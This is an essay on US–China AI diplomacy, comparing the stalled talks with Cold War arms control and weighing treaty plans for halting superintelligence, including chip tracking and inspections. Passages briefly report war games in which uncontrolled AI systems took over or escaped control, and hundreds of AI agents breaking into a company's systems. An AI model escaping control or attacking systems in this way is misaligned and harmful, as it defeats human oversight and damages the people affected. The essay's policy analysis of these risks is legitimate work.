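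The contacts resumed in the same way, when Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to restore them. The countries' most senior officers spoke by video that December, defence officials met in Washington in January 2024, and the theatre commanders held their call in September. The United States had tightened its chip controls only four weeks before Woodside and the underlying disputes remained, so an easing of the rivalry cannot have been the reason they resumed.

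The length of the break suggests a lasting rivalry. Both militaries needed the channel to avoid collisions, but Beijing kept it closed for fifteen months, apparently because it knew that Washington wanted the contacts more. Rivals tend to use lines of communication as leverage, whoever is in office. Direct lines have also failed when they were open. Lim and Kok recall that after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, by accident according to Washington, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Beijing would lose less by closing an AI incident line than by closing the military contacts, because the two countries' ships and aircraft meet every week.

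The arms-control talks are the better comparison for anyone interested in agreements. China suspended them in July 2024, citing US arms sales to Taiwan, a dispute similar to the one over Pelosi's visit. But the talks were already making no progress, and China's much smaller arsenal gives it a lasting reason to avoid them. Neither government announced at Lima that they would resume.

The Taiwan disputes thus gave Beijing occasions to close both military contacts and arms control talks. The presidents later revived the military contacts, which were meant to prevent accidents. They did not revive the arms control talks, which might one day have constrained China's nuclear build-up, although the American proposals were modest. Beijing agreed to another round of AI talks only six weeks after suspending the arms control talks, which suggests that it did not yet expect the AI talks to lead to limits.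 This pattern is tentative because it rests on only two comparisons, and military contacts also had the advantage that commanders on both sides use them.

### Meeting and agreeing to limits

These comparisons suggest that the stalled talks raise two questions, which may have different answers. One is whether officials meet, and the other is whether their governments accept a limit on something at least one of them would otherwise do. Michelle Giuda, a former State Department official who heads the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy at Purdue University, put the difference bluntly after the Geneva talks, saying "At the end of the day, it's not about the meeting," but about advancing American strategic interests.

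Whether officials meet seems to depend mainly on the people involved, the timing and having a subject worth discussing. Military contacts stopped after a visit and resumed after a summit. The AI talks had no sponsor in Washington in 2025 but gained a powerful one in 2026. For four months both governments accepted the idea of talks without arranging any, then held the New York session four days before Xi's visit to the White House. Rivalry shaped what people said at these meetings and made the meetings easier to neglect, but it did not prevent them.

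In the five episodes, neither government accepted a limit that required it to give up much. The Lima statement restated what both were already doing, which is why MacCarthy and Schonander suggest it as a model for the new dialogue. The Shenzhen understanding about military decisions may be more demanding, but nobody has published a text.

The most plausible explanation is that rivalry determines whether the two sides accept limits. The arms-control talks support this, but the AI record cannot confirm it, because the outcome never varied and rivalry was only one of the conditions that stayed constant. No official is known to have proposed a binding limit on AI models in a session of the channel. Bessent dismissed a pause in AI development before he had a formal session in which to ask the Chinese about it. The closest thing to a recorded refusal is the "chips for safety" bargain, which Singer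 says was rejected in 2024, and even that would have required Washington to make a concession on the controls it cared about most.

McGuire's claim that China will concede more as it falls further behind is easier to check, though only roughly. Fudan University cites figures that put the best American models just 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese ones in March 2026. A month later, Mythos showed that an American company had abilities it could withhold from every Chinese institution, and official Chinese interest in talks grew. This fits McGuire's claim so far. But Beijing offered discussion, not restraint, and its interest came partly from fear of accidents, which a wider American lead would not necessarily increase.

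### What arrived together in 2026

The causes of the recovery are hard to rank because relations improved and the danger became visible within about six months of each other. Trump and Xi settled their trade truce in October 2025. Junmin Wang, a sociologist writing for DigiChina, described the Beijing summit as the latest step in six months of de-escalation and noted that the US government had adopted the phrase "strategic stability" in February 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos in April. By May, both the improved relations and the danger gave the presidents good reason to discuss AI, and an official had the authority to arrange it.

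Two periods help a little to separate the causes. Between Busan and early April 2026, relations were better but no AI system had yet alarmed both governments, and the official talks did not resume. The idea of resuming them was already available, since Zhao Hai called for it in January and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February. Better relations do not seem to have been enough. Nor, it seems, was danger, because hundreds of AI agents broke into a company's systems in July and the two governments still did not hold a session until their presidents were about to meet.

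The first of these comparisons is weaker than it looks, because the presidents did not meet between Busan and April. According to Fudan University, events elsewhere repeatedly delayed Trump's visit. If he had gone in the first three months of 2026, before Mythos, and he and Xi had still agreed to an AI dialogue, the case for danger as a cause would be much weaker. Instead, the summit took place five weeks after the Mythos announcement, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the meeting from the effect of the danger.

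It is also unclear how much relations had improved. Fudan cites a survey of American experts by the think tank CSIS in which 57 per cent thought relations had not truly stabilised. It also cites an argument in Foreign Affairs that both governments were using a period of calm to build strength. If that argument is right, supporters of the structural explanation could accept everything that happened in 2026 and still expect the calm to end.

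The record contains no period when AI visibly alarmed both governments while relations between them were bad, but one could come soon. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, Trump's party has lost control of Congress, and the Senate's version of the annual defence bill includes several measures to tighten technology exports to China, which MacCarthy thinks the House could well accept. If relations worsen and officials keep meeting about AI, that would be stronger evidence that AI's dangers influence the two governments than anything they did in 2026.

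## What the record means for plans that begin with a treaty

The United States and China have found it much easier to meet about AI than to accept limits on it. Several of the best-known plans for superintelligence require the two governments to accept binding limits on an industry in which they compete, and to let each other check their compliance.

### Three plans

The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group whose staff think that building superintelligence with present methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on developing superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades. Because nobody can inspect a model's abilities from outside,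 the agreement would cap the computation used to train it, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations).

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need official approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The ban's threshold is low enough to stop the Chinese company DeepSeek from training another model like R1, which used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or OpenAI from training another like gpt-oss-120B, which used about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models. The draft also restricts research into better training methods and chips, because companies could otherwise make more capable models without using more computation.

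MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains the draft's fifteen articles. The United States and China would form an executive council that acts by unanimous consent, and a technical body under it would track chips and inspect data centres. Anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100s, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them into a monitored facility. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored training run. Other countries would join later. Members could use sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military force against a state or group trying to build superintelligence.

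The main new plan of 2026 is less restrictive. On 9 July the AI Futures Project, the American nonprofit behind the forecast *AI 2027*, published a scenario called Plan A, which the group's *AI 2040* presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Co-author Thomas Larsen spoke of spreading the change over "maybe a decade or so", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

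Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explained the terms in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The deal would prohibit an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves much faster than people can follow. Companies would keep developing AI at a slower pace, publish how they train it, and pause when their systems were about as capable as the best human experts, until researchers had solved the remaining safety problems. Each government would regulate its own companies and could see what the other allowed.

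Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the scenario, describes how the two sides would check compliance. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones, and put them all in data centres that both could audit. The project estimates that the two sides could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret programme using the rest would need more than a decade to become dangerous.

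*A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by the London campaign group ControlAI, begins with laws and institutions for countries to adopt immediately, meant to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. International bodies would then keep those measures from collapsing under rivalry between states. ControlAI's later campaign, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, is more explicit about the order, with individual countries passing rules at home and then building enough pressure for a treaty.

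| | MIRI draft, 2025 | Plan A, 2026 | *A Narrow Path*, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would stop | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Rapid self-improvement by AI, and progress beyond a ceiling that the two governments raise together | AI that people cannot control |
| Who must agree | The United States and China, then as many countries as possible | The United States and China, then every country with a major AI programme or a part in making chips | Countries acting at home, then through international institutions |
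| How they would check | Chip tracking, inspectors in data centres, interviews with researchers, national intelligence | Chip tracking, audited data centres, published research | An international oversight system |
| Timetable | Six stages without dates; a halt that may last decades | A deal in 2029 and superintelligence in 2040 | A halt of at least twenty years |

Other proposed treaties are milder. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends a treaty that would let developers exceed a set amount of computation only with oversight. Any of these agreements would require both governments to see the danger, accept limits, agree on verification, and finish in time.

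### Seeing the same danger

Both governments now talk about AI's dangers more than they did in 2024, but the dangers they describe are smaller than the one in the plans. American officials have talked mainly about hackers, terrorists and accidents, which falls well short of a shared belief that superintelligence could end human life. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither government was concerned enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. Kokotajlo guessed in July 2026 that Chinese leaders still did not take loss of control very seriously and thought that time was on their side.

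Supporters of the plans answer that governments could sign for other reasons. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt would also reduce the risk of mass unemployment, misuse and international instability. Kokotajlo expects many people to fear a superintelligent AI in the hands of one president or company, even if they think its makers could control it. Officials in Beijing may well fear American superintelligence more than superintelligence in general.

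Such a fear could push a government towards a treaty or a faster race, and Claude Mythos pushed Washington towards both. Of the four conditions, a shared sense of danger has progressed the most since 2024, but it has not yet made either government willing to slow its own companies.

### Accepting limits

So far neither government has accepted a limit on AI that required it to give up much. Ten days before the September summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also advised readers not to rule it out. The two presidents agreed to talk and to set up the incident channel, but not to slow AI down.

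Kokotajlo thinks China might accept Plan A because it is behind, and its leaders may conclude that the American advantage in computing power will last and that an enforced tie is better than losing. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, doubts this. It puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and lists industries in which China is ahead, including batteries, electricity, industrial robots and electric cars. A confident, rising power might not believe it needs one of the most intrusive agreements in history to save itself.

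Kokotajlo replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is true, but whichever country leads still has a reason to wait. Kokotajlo suspects that Washington is less likely than Beijing to want an agreement, because it is ahead. To want a deal, the leading country would have to believe that its own AI threatened it, so a treaty depends heavily on how both governments see the danger.

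The talks since Geneva also make it easier to judge a trade in Plan A. The United States would give up its lead in algorithms, because companies would have to publish their research, and in return would lock in an advantage in computing power. Washington would give away the kind of knowledge that it accused six Chinese companies of copying in September 2026, and Beijing would accept by treaty the chip shortage it has complained about since the first meeting. Bargains often involve each side conceding what the other most wants, and Kokotajlo says the exact terms are negotiable. But the less ambitious "chips for safety" idea, which Singer discussed for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), has already failed once.

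An American president who wanted the deal would also need others' cooperation to carry it out. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, courts would hear property claims, and a formal treaty requires the Senate's consent. A president could avoid the Senate with an executive agreement, but a successor could then drop it, as Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Plan A would have to survive at least two presidential elections before 2040.

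The AI Futures Project has run about a hundred war games in which people play governments and companies during the arrival of advanced AI. In roughly two of them, as Kokotajlo recalls, the players restricted AI for several years, a new American administration lifted the restrictions, and AI systems that nobody could control then took over. The games reflect the players' assumptions, but the official AI talks did lose their American support when the administration changed in 2025.

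### Agreeing on verification

Analysts interviewed for CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* warned that the race could drive humanity "off a cliff". The treaty plans are meant to make cheating visible, on the assumption that each side will cheat if it can, so they do not depend on the two countries overcoming their distrust.

They also have a good answer to Sullivan's point that nobody can count algorithms as inspectors count missiles. Inspectors could count chips, since training a leading model takes thousands of them and only a few companies can design or make them. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 per cent of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres, and that monitoring devices would add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of a new one. A crash programme to build monitored data centres would take six to eighteen months.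 In an emergency, inspectors could visit existing data centres and confirm that the chips were cold and switched off, though the shutdown would be enormously costly to customers. These estimates come from people who want the plan to succeed, but the chips can be counted whether or not the estimates are right.

The two governments have behaved less encouragingly, and the Chinese side has already suspected hidden flaws or tampering in Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips. Plan A would have chips in new data centres stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the rival country. China would hold the same power over American chips, which might make this more acceptable than a suspected secret switch, but officials who objected to a possible hidden switch would still have to agree to an open one. As an alternative or additional safeguard, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia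 and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them if the deal collapsed.

Chip smuggling is another difficulty because, as Kokotajlo notes, if China's government does not know where all the chips in the country are, it cannot prove that it is keeping a promise, even if it wants to. He would therefore either enforce the American export controls or repeal them. The controls also encourage China to build a separate chip industry, so the longer negotiations take, the less of the supply a few American, Dutch and Taiwanese companies can track. Inspectors would then need regular access to Chinese factories.

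Once inspectors had found something, the two governments would have to decide what it meant. Under the MIRI draft, the executive council approves surprise inspections and rules on violations. If it has two members and acts only by unanimous consent, the United States and China could each block any ruling against themselves. The draft partly addresses this by letting each country rely on its own intelligence and act in emergencies, but rivals can already do both without a treaty.

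Plan A leaves the question more open. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough that American regulators consider dangerous, and the two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a mutual ban. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments will not give a rival the power to wreck their economy without first agreeing how to settle disputes. It adds that radar can show whether a country has launched nuclear missiles, whereas experts, who often disagree, would have to judge whether an advance in AI is dangerous. Kokotajlo answers that the mutual visibility would still be better than what exists now, and that the project would welcome a better procedure. The objection seems stronger than the reply, at least as a prediction of what governments will sign. American and Chinese officials have not yet published a threshold for how serious an incident must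 be to warrant a telephone call.

### The time available

Officials of the two countries first met about AI on 14 May 2024. Stan and others reported that the two presidents agreed on the incident channel in the last week of September 2026. It took 28 months to reach only an agreement to create a line for warnings.

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union took almost nine years to get from a hotline to their first limits on long-range missile forces. They agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the SALT I agreements in May 1972. Their progress also stalled. The two sides were about to announce the start of talks in August 1968 when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and negotiators did not meet until November 1969.

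Under SALT I, each side relied on its own satellites and other means of observation, and neither admitted inspectors. Washington and Moscow first accepted inspections at each other's missile sites in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, 24 years after the hotline. MIRI cites that treaty and START I, signed in 1991, as precedents for the monitoring in its draft, which would begin with this kind of inspection.

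| Precedent | Time it took | The same period counted from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva meeting to agreed incident channel | 28 months | January 2029 |
| Hotline to SALT I | Almost 9 years | 2035 |
| Hotline to the INF Treaty's inspections | About 24 years | 2051 |

Plan A puts the deal in 2029. The two governments would only just meet that date if they moved from a warning line to a treaty as quickly as they moved from Geneva to a warning line. They would be concluding the treaty in January 2029, when Trump's term ends, which is an awkward time for it. A treaty that limits AI is also much harder to negotiate than a warning line, and the governments would need time to install the monitoring.

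Kokotajlo sees a 50 per cent chance that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, so by his own forecast a treaty in 2029 may be too late. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for that milestone range from 2028 to 2033. A treaty signed at the pace of SALT I would miss all of those dates. Readers who expect advanced AI in the 2040s have less reason to worry, but also less reason to want a treaty as drastic as the ones proposed.

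The MIRI draft has no deadlines, but it becomes less effective every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The draft's limit for banning training is 100 times its limit for monitoring. At a threefold annual improvement, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and a company could then train it without being monitored. In 28 months, the required computation would fall about thirteenfold. If efficiency improved sixfold a year instead, the hundredfold drop would take about 31 months. Negotiators could set lower limits, but inspectors would then have to watch smaller and more numerous groups of chips. For these reasons, the draft also restricts research, and Scher and colleagues expect it to work less well if governments adopt it later.

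The Cold War comparison has its own weaknesses. The hotline did not lead step by step to SALT I, and much else happened in the nine years between them. The Soviet Union began to negotiate limits when its missile forces were approaching the size of the American ones. If China behaves the same way, it will resist limits while it is behind, the opposite of what Kokotajlo and McGuire expect.

A shorter interval is more helpful to treaty advocates. In August 1963, less than seven weeks after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could move that quickly because they had been negotiating since 1958 and because they left out underground tests, for which they could not agree on inspections. Governments can accept a limit soon after a crisis if they have already done the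 preparation and can check compliance without entering each other's territory, but the AI plans would require that access.

The 28 months may also exaggerate how slowly the two governments work, since for most of that time nobody in Washington was trying. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and the presidents agreed on the incident channel less than six months later. Once both sides were alarmed, they moved slightly faster than Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban missile crisis. But the 1963 hotline agreement specified the equipment and the route, and the line was working by the end of August, while the AI channel still has no published details.

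### Whether will can change quickly

Supporters of a treaty have answered the objection that governments do not want one. MIRI replies that many policies lack support until they suddenly gain it, and that a near miss, public pressure or better-informed leaders could each change governments' positions. Kokotajlo points to the Trump administration, which went from denouncing licences for AI to ordering a company to restrict its model. His larger example is the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union became allies after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

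The events of 2026 partly support them. Few people who heard Vance in Paris would have predicted that Bessent would offer China a protocol on dangerous models fifteen months later. The American government became more willing to talk and to act at home, but it did not offer to limit American companies in return for limits on Chinese ones.

The war games give another reason for caution. Kokotajlo says the players quite often reach a US–China agreement to shut down data centres, but usually too late, for example after a superintelligent AI has already escaped control. If real governments also need a disaster to convince them, a treaty may not come in time to help.

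Advocates can also argue that an agreement does not require low-level talks first. The Geneva delegations contributed little to the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, so a failed working-level meeting is weak evidence of what leaders could agree to if they cared enough. This is a fair reading of 2024, but the Lima statement was one sentence and still took more than a year to negotiate. A treaty on AI would need far more detailed work.

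Kokotajlo's wartime comparison strengthens the case for regular contact. He imagines hundreds of officials on each side constantly calling each other, as Allied staffs did, with much less emphasis on a single signed text. If Plan A works as he describes, it includes the routine work of staffing the dialogue.

Sceptics reply that talks that set no limits are weak evidence that limits will follow. Their argument is the stronger one so far, because the meetings of 2026 required neither side to give up anything and would probably have looked much the same if both governments had privately ruled out a treaty. An agreement to give notice of large training runs would be stronger evidence, because both sides would have to give up some secrecy.

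They can also cite the Trump administration's rejection of global rules. This is a bigger problem for the MIRI draft than for Plan A, because the draft would create an international technical body and aims to include every country. Kokotajlo insists that Plan A creates no global regulator, and a bilateral arrangement that left Washington in charge of American companies might be easier to defend. But Trump has also opposed strong domestic regulation, and Plan A would require companies to publish their research and build AI more slowly.

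### What else could be done

The alternatives vary in how much they require of Beijing, and some require nothing. Timewell lists three of these, which the AI Futures Project presented alongside its own plan: sabotaging Chinese AI, using part of the American lead for safety work, and racing at full speed. Deterrence by threatened sabotage, under which each country would expect the other to attack any project that came close to dominance, also requires nothing of Beijing.

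These courses could proceed even if talks stall, but they depend on the American lead, which most recent estimates put at well under a year. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, which is too little if safety research needs years. Sabotage would also produce the kind of incident that officials are supposed to explain over the new warning line, and a Chinese official who received an American assurance about an accident would have good reason to doubt it.

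Regulating at home looks more promising. It would meet the Chinese state broadcaster's demand that Washington bind its own companies first, and the United States could do it without another country's agreement.

Kokotajlo now wishes that Plan A had begun this way. He told 80,000 Hours that China would take talks more seriously if the United States had already given something up. One of his suggestions is to require leading companies to use at least 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers, compared with perhaps half now, leaving at most 20 per cent for research and training. He guesses this would slow progress by a quarter to a half, and thinks China would gain only a little because its companies learn so much from American ones. Scher and colleagues expect China to recover faster, but their estimate assumes a complete US pause, so both views could be right. ControlAI also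 puts national laws first, so two of the three groups now begin with domestic rules.

Small joint steps come next. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) compares AI risk to disease, which suits the present agreements better than the comparison to arms control. Health ministries can warn each other about an outbreak without first agreeing to limit anything. The incident channel and Singer's proposal to compare testing methods fit that model, and both have the support of officials or experts in the two countries.

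They also appear on the way to the MIRI treaty. In the first stage, the presidents pledge not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets, and the two governments begin to track chips and make limited declarations. In the second, they open secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most important systems, and give notice of major training runs. Scher and colleagues call this sequence hypothetical. Measured against it, the United States and China have the nuclear statement from Lima and an agreed line, but no pledge on cyberattacks, no declarations and no notice of training.

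Judging by the Cold War, even a modest next step can take years. The hotline gave Washington and Moscow a way to send a warning, but they did not promise to warn each other of nuclear accidents until September 1971, eight years later. The AI channel is ahead in one respect, because the two governments designed it for incidents from the beginning. Turning "should be able to" into a duty would be the most useful thing the dialogue could do soon. But small steps do nothing to slow the race, so anyone who shares Kokotajlo's forecast will find them far too little on their own.

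The most ambitious alternative keeps the treaty but delays signing until a crisis. Experts would write the text and build the monitoring equipment now. Astral Codex Ten cites Milton Friedman's view that political change comes in crises and is shaped by whoever has a plausible plan ready, and Scher and colleagues also want measures prepared for a crisis. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes research on verification for agreements between parties that distrust each other. It also recommends extending the American lead over China, which may give Washington more leverage but would make Beijing more suspicious of the verification.

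This approach fits the evidence better than a plan that needs a treaty by a fixed date. Years of earlier negotiation helped make the 1963 test ban possible, and in 2026 alarm over a model did more to restart the talks than two years of goodwill. Preparation would also shorten the six to eighteen months that Kokotajlo allows for new data centres. It would not guarantee that the two governments interpreted a crisis the same way. If an American model caused the disaster, Beijing might want a treaty while Washington wanted to repair the fault and continue. If the crisis gave one side a decisive advantage, that side would have the least interest in signing.

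Preparing a treaty also requires Chinese participants, because a text and devices designed only by Americans would meet the same suspicion as the H20. The Track 2 groups are the obvious place to begin, since they took five years to agree on definitions for a much smaller subject. They could test a monitoring device on a few chips in each country without committing either government to anything.
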